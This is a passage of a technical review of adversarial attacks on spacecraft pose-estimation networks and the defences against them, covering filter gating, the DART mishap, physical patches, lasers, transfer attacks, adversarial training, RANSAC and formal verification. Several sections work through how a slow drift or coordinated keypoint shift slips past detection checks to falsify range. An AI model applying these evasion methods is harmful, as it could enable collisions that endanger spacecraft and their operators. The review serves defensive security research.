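Here y is the measurement, h(x) is the value expected from the current estimate x, and r is the innovation. P describes the uncertainty of the estimate, H converts it into the units of the measurement, and R describes the measurement noise. W is therefore the expected spread of the innovation, and m is the size of the innovation relative to that spread. When the measurement is a single number, m is |r|/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the innovation. If m exceeds a chosen limit, called the gate, the software discards the measurement.

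Suppose the chaser is holding still relative to the target, σ is 0.1 metres, and the gate is three times that, or 0.3 metres. With normally distributed errors, the filter would discard about 0.3% of genuine measurements. If an attack suddenly shifts the measured distance by 0.5 metres, the innovation is well outside the gate, so the filter discards the measurement and keeps its prediction.

Now suppose the false distance grows by only 0.02 metres per frame. Take a simple filter that assumes the distance is constant and has a gain of 0.4, which means that it corrects its estimate by 40% of each innovation. The next innovation consists of the remaining 60% plus the new drift:

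r_next = 0.6r + 0.02

Starting from zero, the innovations grow to 0.02, 0.032, 0.039 and so on, levelling off at 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 metres. That is half of one standard deviation, so every measurement passes. After 50 frames, the measured distance is wrong by 1 metre and the filter's estimate by 0.97 metres.

If the attack then stops, the first genuine measurement differs from the prediction by 0.97 metres. The gate that stopped the sudden jump rejects this measurement too, so the false estimate remains. A well-designed filter would eventually accept genuine measurements again, because its uncertainty grows while it rejects measurements, and the gate widens. Carpenter and D'Souza describe a related fault, in which a filter discards good data because its computed uncertainty is too small. They suggest resetting the uncertainty while keeping the estimate, but only when there is reason to think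 that the estimate is still sound, which it would not be after a slow attack.

This weakness is common to checks of this kind. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016), which concerns automated road junctions, shows that a lower threshold leaves less room for undetected attacks. However, it also makes the software reject more genuine measurements.

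#### What a better model of the motion changes

If a filter predicts the motion well, it can use a lower gain, and a slow drift then produces a larger innovation. With a gain of 0.05 in the same example, the innovation would approach 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 metres. It would cross the 0.3-metre gate at the 28th frame, when the estimate would be wrong by about a quarter of a metre.

Most real filters also estimate velocity, so they can treat a steady drift in the pose estimate as real motion, and the innovation then shrinks towards zero. But the chaser's software has a record of the chaser's thruster firings, and a dead satellite does not fire any, so a change in relative velocity with no firing is suspicious.

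Orbital motion also links the coordinates. If a chaser in the same circular orbit as its target, about 700 kilometres up, gains 2 centimetres per second along the orbit, it will rise or sink by about 7 metres relative to the target in ten minutes. An attacker who falsified only the distance for that long would produce a path that orbital mechanics does not allow. Over 50 seconds, however, the vertical shift would be only about 5 centimetres, which is easy to miss.

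In *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking*, Park and D'Amico (2022) built a filter that uses a motion model to track the target's relative orbit, orientation and rotation. A network supplies both keypoints and a directly regressed pose. The filter tests each keypoint, the position and the orientation separately, and rejects any that fall outside a 99% gate, which for a keypoint is about three times the expected spread. If every measurement fails, the filter relies on its motion model until the next image.

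Park and D'Amico tested the filter on laboratory images of Tango covering two simulated orbits, with one image every five seconds. In the harder of two sequences, the network alone had a mean attitude error of about 17°, with some extreme failures. The filter's attitude error settled below 2° and its position error below 0.1 metres. This is good evidence that a filter can cope with a network that sometimes fails badly, but weaker evidence about attacks, because they tested none and an attacker can choose errors that fit the model.

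Their filter might help a patient attacker because it adjusts its assumed uncertainty about the motion using its corrections over the last 60 images. A run of corrections in the same direction could raise that uncertainty, and with it the gain. In *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, Park and D'Amico (2023) also retrain the network in flight, using the filter's estimates as the correct answers. This reduced errors in their tests, but if an attack had already biased the filter, retraining would build the same bias into the network.

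Some established practices could expose a slow drift. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends estimating sensor biases and keeping a backup trajectory that uses no measurements after the start. A growing difference between the backup and the filter's estimate would be a warning sign, although the backup also becomes less accurate with time. The filter can estimate a bias only if some other information reveals it, and when a single camera is the only sensor, that information has to come from the motion model.

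### DART: a collision without an attacker

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, launched on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. DART used no neural network, and MUBLCOM was a cooperative target, with a GPS receiver and reflectors for DART's laser-based sensor. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the two spacecraft collided less than 11 hours into the mission.

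DART's trouble began in its navigation software, which compared its estimates of position and speed with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's measurements, the opposite of what the filter in the example above does. That receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, a known fault that the team had not corrected. At that rate, an uncorrected position error would reach 108 metres in three minutes. The estimate soon diverged from the measurements again, and the software reset about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

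The cycle continued because engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, without adequate testing. With the lower gain, the software gave its own estimates too much weight and could not recover after a reset. NASA's investigators found that the original, higher gain would have broken the cycle. A low gain helps against a slow drift in the measurements, but it makes recovering from a wrong estimate harder.

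The bad data made DART fire its thrusters repeatedly, which wasted fuel, and miss a waypoint. The waypoint was a sphere of 6.3 metres radius, 200 metres behind the target satellite, MUBLCOM. Passing through it would have switched DART's close-range sensor to measuring distance, but DART missed it by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept supplying accurate directions to MUBLCOM but never the range, so DART steered accurately towards a satellite whose distance it had wrong. A single camera could produce the same dangerous combination of accurate direction and wrong distance, since it measures sideways position much better than distance.

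DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same navigation data as the guidance system and could not prevent the collision. At impact, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data indicated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. MUBLCOM did not appear to suffer significant damage, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

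DART is strong evidence that a navigation error can pass through guidance and collision avoidance and cause an impact, but it does not show how easily an attacker could create such an error through a camera. The investigators found that the team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working and gave degraded data. That gap would also matter in an attack. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

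## How could an attacker change the images in orbit?

In the pose experiments described so far, researchers edited the pixels on a computer. An attacker in orbit would have to change what the camera sees or what its electronics record. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a demonstration of this against a spacecraft pose network, and *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* left it as an open problem. The available evidence comes from printed objects, drones, cars and one satellite sensor on a laboratory bench. It suggests that a pattern on the target's surface could work, while light and electrical interference seem more likely to blind the camera than to let the attacker control the pose estimate. An attacker whose software already runs on the chaser would not need any of these methods.

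### A pattern on the target's surface

Painting a pattern on the target, or covering part of it with patterned film, requires physical access. Before launch, the owner, the manufacturer and the launch provider have it. After launch, an attacker would need a second spacecraft to reach and touch the target, which is harder than most of the missions the attack would disrupt. The most likely attacker is therefore the target's own operator, who may not want others to inspect the satellite closely. A company that removes debris faces less risk, because most derelict satellites reached orbit before anyone trained a network to recognise them.

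*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a variation in which the attacker sticks a small, inconspicuous patch on the camera lens to mislead object detectors. The patch stays in view whichever way the target turns. But the attacker would need access to the chaser before launch, and engineers calibrating the camera might well notice the same mark in every picture.

#### Why ordinary perturbations fail on real objects

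A perturbation calculated for one image works only if each change reaches the right pixel. A painted square one centimetre wide covers three pixels at 10 metres and one pixel at 30 metres when the camera's focal length is 3,000 pixels, so finer detail blurs together at long range. As the target rotates, the pattern turns, narrows and moves out of view. The lens and sensor add blur and noise. Paint also changes only the part of the image that the painted surface fills, whereas FGSM can change every pixel.

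Sunlight sets another limit. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, calculate the appearance of a patch in a photograph as

I_P = H(P)·(I₁ − I₀) + I₀

H(P) is the pattern as seen from the camera's position. I₀ and I₁ are the images that the camera would record with an all-black and an all-white patch. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. In the hard shadows of orbit, a black patch and a white one look almost the same, so I₁ − I₀ is close to zero and the pattern has almost no effect.

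*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists similar difficulties for patches seen from the air: long distances, large changes of scale, and varying viewpoints, light and weather. It also cites evidence that a patch that works with one camera can fail with another.

#### Optimising over many simulated views

The usual answer is to look for a pattern that works on average over many views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this Expectation Over Transformation. To make a classifier choose a wrong label y, the attacker looks for the surface texture x′ that maximises

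E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a randomly chosen rendering, which turns a texture into an image of the object from some distance and angle, in some light. P is the probability that the network assigns to y, and E is the average over all renderings. The second term penalises visible differences d from the original texture x, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The computer repeats a short cycle:

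1. It renders the object in a batch of random views, 40 at a time in Athalye and colleagues' 3D tests.
2. It calculates how the average result would change with each point of the texture. For a fixed view, every image pixel is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the derivatives are easy to obtain.
3. It adjusts the texture slightly and replaces some of the views with new ones.

For real objects, Athalye and colleagues also varied the camera noise, the lighting and the printer's colour errors. They 3D-printed a turtle designed to make a standard classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and identified it correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and identified it correctly in 10%. It had recognised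 ordinary prints of both objects every time.

This is strong evidence that a printed pattern can survive changes of viewpoint. To adapt the method to pose estimation, an attacker would replace the wrong label with a shifted pose, which is different in every view. This is also harder than making a classifier label the turtle a rifle from most angles, because the pose errors must stay consistent from frame to frame or the navigation filter may reject them.

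Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. An approach from 60 to 10 metres towards a rotating target in changing sunlight covers a very wide range, so the pattern would probably have to be large and obvious. Many physical tests have been far less demanding. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes one in which researchers photographed printed patches from at most one metre away and at most 30° to either side. An attacker who optimises the pattern on rendered images also faces the synthetic-to-real gap, as the operator does.

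#### Patches against drone navigation

The nearest published comparison to a rendezvous is an attack on visual odometry, which works out a camera's own motion from successive images. Nemcovsky and colleagues simulated drone flights near a building with a 30-metre square patch on its wall. They optimised one pattern over a set of flights and tested it on flights from other starting points. After 10 metres, the error in the estimated position was 61% of the distance flown, compared with about 26% for a plain dark square. Random patterns did not increase the error, so the attack depended on the structure of the pattern.

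Larger patches caused larger errors. The patch that caused the 61% error filled 22% of the image on average. A patch filling 10% caused a 48% error, and one filling 7.5% caused a 31% error, little more than the plain square did. In a closed-loop test over 45 metres, where the drone steered by its own estimates, the large patch raised the error only from about 63% to 71%, because the navigation was already poor.

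Nemcovsky and colleagues also used footage from a small drone in an indoor arena. The error rose from about 15% to 19% on flights they had not used to optimise the pattern. They appear to have added the pattern to the recorded frames digitally, rather than printing and filming it.

These results apply only partly to spacecraft pose estimation. Odometry is easier to disrupt because it adds up the motion between frames, so small errors accumulate, while a pose network makes a new estimate from each image. But a spacecraft pose estimator usually crops the image to the target, so at any range, a patch covering a quarter of the target's visible area could fill roughly as much of the network's input as the large patch on the building did.

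Patches can also disrupt older tracking methods. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori report that a patch displaying moving content in a simulated scene caused serious errors in feature-based odometry, which follows distinct points from frame to frame. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues altered the position estimates of mapping software with a patch on the road that they describe as unnoticeable.

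A pattern could also work by hiding information, as the symmetric textures in *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* do. Spacecraft pose networks already tend to confuse nearly symmetric views of Tango, so making a target look more symmetric might cause large attitude errors even if the attacker can't control individual pixels. This is speculative, because nobody seems to have tested it on a spacecraft.

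### Light on the target or into the lens

An attacker who uses light does not have to touch the target and can switch the light off afterwards. However, projecting a detailed pattern onto a satellite requires a clear view of it from nearby, which in practice means having another spacecraft there.

*SLAP* (2020) shows that patterns from a projector can stop networks from detecting stop signs. In dim light, patterns made for one network also worked well on others, but they worked much less well at 300 lux, roughly the level in an office, and above. Direct sunlight in orbit exceeds 100,000 lux. It would also weaken an attack on a known network, because a projector can only add light and the Sun would drown most of it out. The attack would work better in the Earth's shadow, if the chaser carried a lamp and continued its approach there.

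Light aimed into the lens, whether weak or strong, could spoil an estimate, but it doesn't give the attacker the separate control over thousands of pixels that the digital attacks had. The lens focuses a distant source to a small spot, so a weak beam affects only the pixels where the source appears. Cyr, Long and colleagues explain in *Position Paper* that a stronger beam causes flare over much of the image.

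### Disturbing the sensor electronics

The attacker could instead interfere with the hardware that turns light into numbers. Cyr and colleagues cite ground experiments in which electromagnetic interference altered the output of vehicle cameras and sound altered the readings of motion sensors. Sound cannot cross a vacuum, so only electromagnetic interference could work between spacecraft. The attacker would need a transmitter close enough, or powerful enough, to affect a camera built to withstand radiation and electrical noise.

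*TPatch* (2024) combines a patterned patch on a surface with interference to the camera. The patch stays harmless until a signal distorts the camera's image in a way the attacker planned. *TPatch* used sound as the trigger, so an attack in orbit would need a different one. A dormant patch is still worrying because it could pass every test that engineers ran before launch.

#### What the case for sensor spoofing rests on

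In a 2023 paper at SpaceSec, a workshop on the security of space systems, Cyr and colleagues examined how an attacker could spoof seven kinds of satellite sensor: star and horizon trackers, light sensors, inertial units, solar cells, temperature sensors, pressure sensors and payload cameras. Spoofing makes a sensor report a false but believable value, while jamming only stops it from working. An attacker could use a laser from the ground, an aircraft or another spacecraft. Cyr and colleagues expect attacks on solar cells and temperature sensors to need little sophistication, and attacks on cameras to need a lot.

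Their calculations consist of a standard formula for the intensity at the centre of a laser beam at distance z:

I = (2P/πw²) / (1 + (z/z_R)²),  z_R = πw²/(M²λ)

P is the laser's power, w the initial beam radius, λ the wavelength and M² a measure of beam quality. Far beyond z_R, the intensity falls with the square of the distance. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, would then receive about 5,000 times less light per square metre than one 500 kilometres overhead. A laser on the ground must also shine through turbulent air and, if the satellite is in low orbit, follow it as it crosses the sky in minutes.

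Cyr and colleagues do not calculate the power an attack would need, and they report no measurements of their own. They note that spoofing on the ground had worked only at distances under 100 metres. This range is far shorter than the distance from the ground to orbit, but it would be enough for a hostile spacecraft beside the chaser during its final approach.

In the doctoral thesis *Characterizing Laser Signal Injection and its Impact on the Security*, Cyr (2023) shone blue, green and red lasers at a sun sensor made for small satellites, using a bright torch to simulate the Sun. Changing the sensor's reading substantially required laser light comparable in intensity to the simulated sunlight. Cyr considered that intensity difficult to deliver over distances in space.

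The sun sensor result has little bearing on pose networks. Sun sensors measure the direction of the Sun relative to the spacecraft carrying them (Herman, Pinon Fischer and Mavris, 2025, *Sun sensor calibration algorithms*). A false reading could make the chaser miscalculate its own attitude and turn its camera away from the target, but it would not change the images.

### Attacking a network without having a copy

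Most of the attacks above assume that the attacker has the network. An attacker without it would have to develop the attack on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the real one. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, expect this to work because the aerospace industry is collaborative and often trains its models on similar data. Pose estimators also increasingly share a starting point. Park and D'Amico used transfer learning, which adapts a network trained for another task, and Church and Nikolian began with a public vision model.

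The best evidence that attacks transfer between pose networks comes from tests on everyday objects. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* reports an attack calculated on a network that divides images into regions, then applied to PVNet, a keypoint network. The attack reduced PVNet's score for accurate poses from 99.52 to 19.65. Two earlier transfer methods using the same substitute network reduced it only to 51.93 and 91.18. These attacks were digital, but they show that an attacker may not need a substitute that estimates pose.

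Results from other tasks are less encouraging for an attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025), Malone, Claxton and colleagues studied software that finds a robot's position by matching its camera image to stored images of known places. They calculated FGSM perturbations on one network, MixVPR, and tested the perturbed images on three others.

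| Network | Correct matches, original images | Correct matches, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (source of the attack) | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |

The attack clearly transferred, but it lost most of its strength. Even this result may overstate the attack's strength, because Malone and colleagues used the true locations to calculate the perturbations. SALAD builds on DINOv2, the predecessor of the model Church and Nikolian adapted, and its mean position error rose only from 1.80 to 2.43 metres. These results don't show what would happen if the substitute and the real network shared the same pretrained base, the case that matters most for spacecraft.

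A false distance is the most dangerous error in a rendezvous. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020), perturbations made a network misjudge the scale of a whole scene, but they did not transfer to networks with different architectures. An attacker might overcome this by optimising against several networks at once. In *STA* (2019), an object designed to mislead one visual tracker had no noticeable effect on two others, while an object optimised against all three misled all three. This does not show that the object would have misled a tracker the attackers did not have.

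Nobody appears to have measured how well attacks designed against one spacecraft pose network work on another, although the public datasets make this one of the easier gaps to fill. Results from other tasks suggest that an attacker would have a reasonable chance of success if they correctly guessed which pretrained network the target was built on, but would often fail otherwise.

### Is it simpler to jam or dazzle the camera?

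An attacker who could do any of this would arguably have easier options. Cyr and colleagues cite work showing, in theory and by experiment, that an 8-kilowatt laser can jam a satellite's light detectors from 5 kilometres away. Dazzling a camera requires neither knowledge of the network nor a 3D model of the target. Thummala and colleagues say that an attacker who can already send commands to a spacecraft is unlikely to bother with subtle changes to its inputs.

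Cyr replies that spoofing is harder to notice. An operator whose sensor is jammed knows at once that someone may be attacking, whereas a slightly wrong measurement looks like a sensor fault. A chaser that loses its camera can stop or back away if its designers planned for that, but one that receives a believable false distance may keep closing, as DART did. An attacker who wants to delay a mission would dazzle the camera, while one who wants a collision that looks like an accident has a reason to falsify the measurements slightly.

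The reply is weaker for lasers than for painted patterns. According to Cyr, a beam from far away would spread over the whole spacecraft, and the craft's sun sensors or solar cells could register the extra light. The sceptic is probably right for now about light and electronic interference. A painted pattern is harder to dismiss because it emits nothing, needs no attacking spacecraft nearby, and could affect every chaser that later approached the target.

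## Can training or design make the model resist attack?

As of December 2026, no published training method or network design appears to have made a spacecraft pose estimator withstand an attacker who knows its weights. In the closest comparison, on household objects, keypoint methods kept more of their accuracy than direct regression but still lost most of it. Two methods, from 2024 and 2026, can prove that some keypoint networks tolerate certain changes to pictures of parked airliners, but their proofs do not cover the pixel patterns that attackers calculate.

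### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set, each labelled with the correct pose. The computer usually makes new ones throughout training, because an attack calculated on last week's weights may not work on today's. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here y is the true pose, the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the limit, and E is the average over the training images. In practice nobody can find the true maximum, so the computer attacks each batch of images with a method such as iterative FGSM and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked images.

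For a nearly linear network, an attack can move an output by at most ε·Σ|g_i|, where g_i is the output's derivative with respect to pixel i. Adversarial training therefore in effect penalises the total size of the derivatives. The network can reduce that total by responding less to faint detail, but that detail may be useful. In the hard shadows of orbit, an antenna might differ from its background by only a few grey levels. An attacker with an ε of 0.05 can change each pixel by about 13 levels, which is enough to draw a false antenna or to erase the real one, and no training can recover detail that has been erased from the image.

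Khadka and colleagues tried two defences on the ResNet-50 they had attacked: adversarial training and feature squeezing, which simplifies the image before the network processes it. Attacks still often succeeded after adversarial training, and they concluded that the model remained vulnerable and needed more work. This is reasonable evidence that the standard defences do not easily protect a direct-regression network. It is weaker evidence about accurate estimators, because theirs was inaccurate even before the attacks.

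There are also general reasons to expect only partial protection from adversarial training. An attacker who obtains the retrained weights can use them to calculate a new perturbation. Training on perturbations within a fixed ε gives no assurance against the optimisation-based attack, which has no such limit. And if the attacks used in training shift only one coordinate, they do little to train the network against shifts in the others.

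#### What does it cost?

Adversarial training adds computation on the ground, where the network is trained. A five-step attack needs five forward and backward passes through the network before each normal training pass, so training takes roughly six times as long. Running the finished network on the chaser takes no more computation than before, because adversarial training changes the values of the weights without adding any.

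The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is harder to estimate. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually do somewhat worse on unaltered images, but nobody appears to have published a figure for this loss in a spacecraft pose network in 2025 or 2026. It could matter a good deal, because the best mean attitude error on the SPEED+ lightbox images is 1.17°, and one more degree of error would nearly double it.

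### Why lighting tests are a poor guide

Augmentation, which randomly varies the training images, clearly helps with difficult lighting. It is tempting to assume that it also helps against attacks, but the two kinds of robustness depend on different quantities. For a nearly linear network, the typical shift caused by random noise of standard deviation σ, and the largest shift an attacker can cause, are

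noise: σ·√(Σg_i²)  attack: ε·Σ|g_i|

Training on noisy images reduces the effect of random noise on the model's output. The effect of an adversarial change usually falls too, but in the earlier linear example it starts 224 times larger than the effect of random noise of the same size.

*CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) describes a way to train an estimator without a computer model of the target. It uses a NeRF, a network that learns to redraw a scene from new viewpoints, to generate more training images from a small set of photographs. Starting from 400 photographs taken under the harsh light of a sunlamp, the estimator scored 0.096 on other sunlamp images and 0.291 on lightbox images, where lower is better. That is a good result for such poor photographs, but the estimator did better in the kind of light it had trained on. An attacker's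 pattern doesn't resemble any kind of lighting, so these scores don't show that the estimator would resist an attack.

*Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that more realistic training images can make a network more accurate but less resistant to attack. It compares two versions of GDR-Net, a direct-regression network for household objects. One was trained on real photographs and ordinary synthetic images, the other on real photographs and physically realistic renderings. On unaltered images of partly hidden objects, the version trained on realistic renderings got 56% of poses right and the other got 47%. Under attack, they got 5.4% and 9.6% right, respectively. When the attack was half as strong, they got 17% and 25%.

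### Cleaning up the image

Feature squeezing tries to remove the perturbation instead of training the network to tolerate it. One version reduces the bit depth by rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Another smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The software can then compare the network's outputs on the original and squeezed images and treat a large difference as a sign of attack.

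Rounding erases small changes in a black sky, but not all of those on a textured surface. With 4 bits per pixel there are 16 allowed values, 17 grey levels apart, while an ε of 0.01 changes a pixel by only about 2.5 levels. On a textured surface, some pixels already lie close to a rounding boundary. If brightness values are spread evenly, the attack pushes about 15% of the pixels across one, and each of those jumps by 17 levels. The average change is still about 2.5 levels, all in the directions the attacker chose. A linear network's output would therefore move as far as it did without the defence, about half a metre in the earlier example.

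Real networks are not linear, and rounding can still break up a perturbation that depends on precise values. Rounding also removes shadow detail, since any pixel below about grey level 8 becomes black. Smoothing works better against fine patterns, but an attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when computing the perturbation or use coarser patterns.

The comparison step is also harder with poses than with a classifier's labels, which either change or don't. Two pose estimates always differ a little, so engineers have to choose how many centimetres or degrees count as suspicious, and an attacker can aim to stay below that threshold. The comparison also takes time on board, because checking the original against a rounded copy and a smoothed copy requires three passes, or about 0.4 seconds with Church and Nikolian's network on the Jetson module.

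Cleaning attacked images can make pose estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues tested two cleaning methods on attacked images of one object, using the keypoint network PVNet. Without cleaning, 19.65% of poses were correct. Pixel deflection, which swaps some pixels for nearby ones and then removes noise, raised this to 20.25%, while JPEG compression, which weakens some attacks on classifiers, lowered it to 1.74%. They did not report how compression affected PVNet on clean images, so part of the drop may have come from the compression itself.

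#### Turning the image turns the answer

Some defences for classifiers rotate, shift or resize the image at random, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was calculated for. A cat is still a cat in a slightly tilted picture. A spacecraft's pose changes with the picture. If the software turns the image by an angle θ about its centre, the correct answer becomes

R′ = R_z(θ)·R,  t′ = R_z(θ)·t

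where R_z(θ) is a rotation about the camera's line of sight. A random turn of 5° therefore adds 5° of attitude error. Enlarging the image by 2% makes the target seem 2% closer, which is 0.6 metres at a range of 30 metres.

The software knows how it changed the image, so it can reverse the effect on the estimate. Church and Nikolian do something like this to improve accuracy. Their best results combine three separately trained networks, each run on the image in four orientations. An attacker would have to mislead most of the twelve outputs in a consistent way, which is probably harder than misleading one. But Athalye and colleagues' method optimises a pattern over many views at once, and nobody appears to have tested whether the combination resists it. Twelve passes in sequence on the Jetson would take about 1.6 seconds, too slow for a camera that delivers several images a second.

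Other classifier defences have no obvious equivalent for direct-regression networks. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second classifier on the first one's category probabilities, which these networks do not output.

### Do keypoints and outlier rejection help?

Another approach is to limit how much the network can affect the pose. Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, cite vulnerability to attack as one reason to prefer keypoints and a PnP solver over direct regression. Wang and Aouf also worked on the simulated approach to Jason-1. The new system estimates the pose of the International Space Station. In simulated dockings, its position error stayed below 0.30% of the distance and its orientation error below 1.14°.

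The paper's stated contributions cover network types, lighting, approach paths and a way of choosing training images. They do not include an attack test. The case for security therefore seems to rest on the design, and in particular on RANSAC, a procedure that discards points that do not fit the rest. Khalil and colleagues use it as follows:

1. The software picks four keypoints at random and computes a pose from them.
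2. It uses this pose to predict where every keypoint should appear in the image.
3. It counts the keypoints that the network placed within 4 pixels of the prediction.
4. It repeats this up to 1,000 times and keeps the pose with the highest count.
5. It recomputes the pose from all the keypoints that agreed with the winner.

This works very well against scattered mistakes. If 70% of the keypoints are right, a random group of four contains only right ones about 24% of the time. 26 tries then give a 99.9% chance of drawing at least one such group, far fewer than a limit of 1,000 allows.

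RANSAC checks only whether the keypoints are consistent with one another, so it can accept points that are all wrong in a consistent way. The target in the earlier example is one metre across and 10 metres away, and spans 300 pixels. If an attack moves a single keypoint at its edge by 7.5 pixels, the software discards that point. If the attack instead moves every keypoint outward by 5% of its distance from the centre, the edge points also move by 7.5 pixels, but a target at 9.52 metres would produce almost exactly the same pattern. The mismatch is less than half a pixel even for points half a metre nearer or farther than the target's centre, so all the points pass the 4-pixel test and the range is wrong by 48 centimetres.

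An attacker may not need to move every keypoint. If six of eleven keypoints shift together by a large amount, they can form the biggest group, and the software then throws out the five correct ones.

#### Evidence from household objects

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether this happens. They applied their transfer attack, calculated on a substitute network, to three pose networks. The attack changed no pixel by more than 16 grey levels out of 255. They counted a pose as correct if the average error over the object's surface was below 10% of the object's diameter.

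| Network | Design | Correct poses, original images | Correct poses, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-Net | direct regression | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| CDPN | matches many image points to the 3D model, then PnP | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| PVNet | keypoints, then PnP with RANSAC | 85.3% | 18.6% |

PVNet, the keypoint network, did best under attack, though it was the least accurate of the three without one. The networks differ in more than their solvers, so the comparison cannot show how much of PVNet's advantage came from RANSAC. Results also varied widely between objects. Under attack, PVNet still got 41% of poses right for a toy iron but almost none for a drill.

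The attack targeted the region that most influenced the substitute network and tried to move it by 110 to 160 pixels. Zhang and colleagues plotted PVNet's internal maps, which it uses to locate the keypoints, and found that the maps had moved and become slightly deformed. That is close to the coordinated shift that RANSAC cannot detect. An attacker with PVNet's own weights could probably have done more damage.

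RANSAC makes a white-box attack on such a system harder because it supplies no derivatives, but Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the attack impossible. Theau and Ducoffe replaced the solver in their runway system with a version that does supply derivatives, and some newer designs remove RANSAC altogether. *Single-Stage 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2019) notes that keypoint networks usually find each point independently, and that RANSAC imposes consistency only afterwards. It proposes replacing the solver with a network so that engineers can train the whole system together. The same change would give an attacker derivatives all the way from the pose back to the image.

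Networks that also used depth measurements did far better. Their average share of correct poses fell from 99.8% to 89.5% in the worst of three cases and from 95.3% to 94.8% in the best. But the attack changed only the colour image, so the results are evidence that a second kind of measurement helps when the attacker has not altered it, and a chaser with a single camera has no second kind of measurement.

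### Proving that the keypoints stay in place

Experiments can only show that particular attacks fail. Formal verification tries to prove that no image in a defined set can push the output beyond a limit. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* for a system that uses a keypoint network and a PnP solver to find the pose of an airliner parked at an airport from 23 keypoints.

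The set consists of blends. Luo and colleagues start with one photograph X₀ and make a few altered copies X₁ to X_n, for instance by pasting in a vehicle or a person. The proof covers every image of the form

X = α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + α_nX_n, with all α_i ≥ 0 and α₀ + … + α_n = 1

To verify an image, a linear approximation of the PnP solver first converts the allowed pose error into an allowed error for each keypoint. The verification software then calculates a set of outputs that contains everything the network could produce from the blends. If every output in that set keeps all the keypoints within their limits, the image passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the set may include outputs the network would never produce.

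Giving each keypoint its own limit makes the method cautious, because several keypoints can exceed their limits while their errors cancel and the pose remains acceptable. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check all the keypoints together. Their software searches the set for an output whose keypoints jointly break the pose requirement, using a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the search proves that no such output exists, the image passes.

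The table compares the methods on images where one pasted object overlaps the airliner. It covers only photographs on which the network was accurate enough to begin with. The last column gives the share that passed a simple test with 100 random blends, which is an upper limit on the share that any proof could cover.

| Allowed error in each angle; in the three position coordinates | Proved, keypoints together (2026) | Proved, keypoints separately (2024) | Passed random tests |
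|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 95.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 64.2% | 0% | 96.3% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 6.2% | 0% | 76.3% |

The joint method is a large improvement, but it proves little at the accuracy a rendezvous needs. Only 6 of 97 photographs passed even with a tolerance of 2 metres in range, which is a serious error when the target is 10 metres away. The pass rate also falls as the set of blends grows, and was 51.6% with four overlapping objects and the loosest limits.

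The guarantee is strict for the keypoints but slightly less strict for the pose, because of the linear approximation. Luo and colleagues checked the approximation by sampling extreme keypoint errors within the allowed limits. In the worst setting, 98.8% of the samples gave an acceptable pose.

#### What the proofs leave out

Neither method has a published test on spacecraft images. The sets of images they cover are also very different from those available to an attacker, since a set built from four altered copies has only four quantities to vary and a pixel perturbation has tens of thousands. Both methods can handle a change in brightness of up to 2 grey levels out of 255, but that change raises or lowers every pixel together, whereas an FGSM attack of the same size chooses the direction for each pixel separately. In the linear example, with weights of mixed sign, the uniform change would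 typically move the output by about 2 millimetres and the attack by 39 centimetres, so an engineer can infer almost nothing about the attack from a proof about the uniform change.

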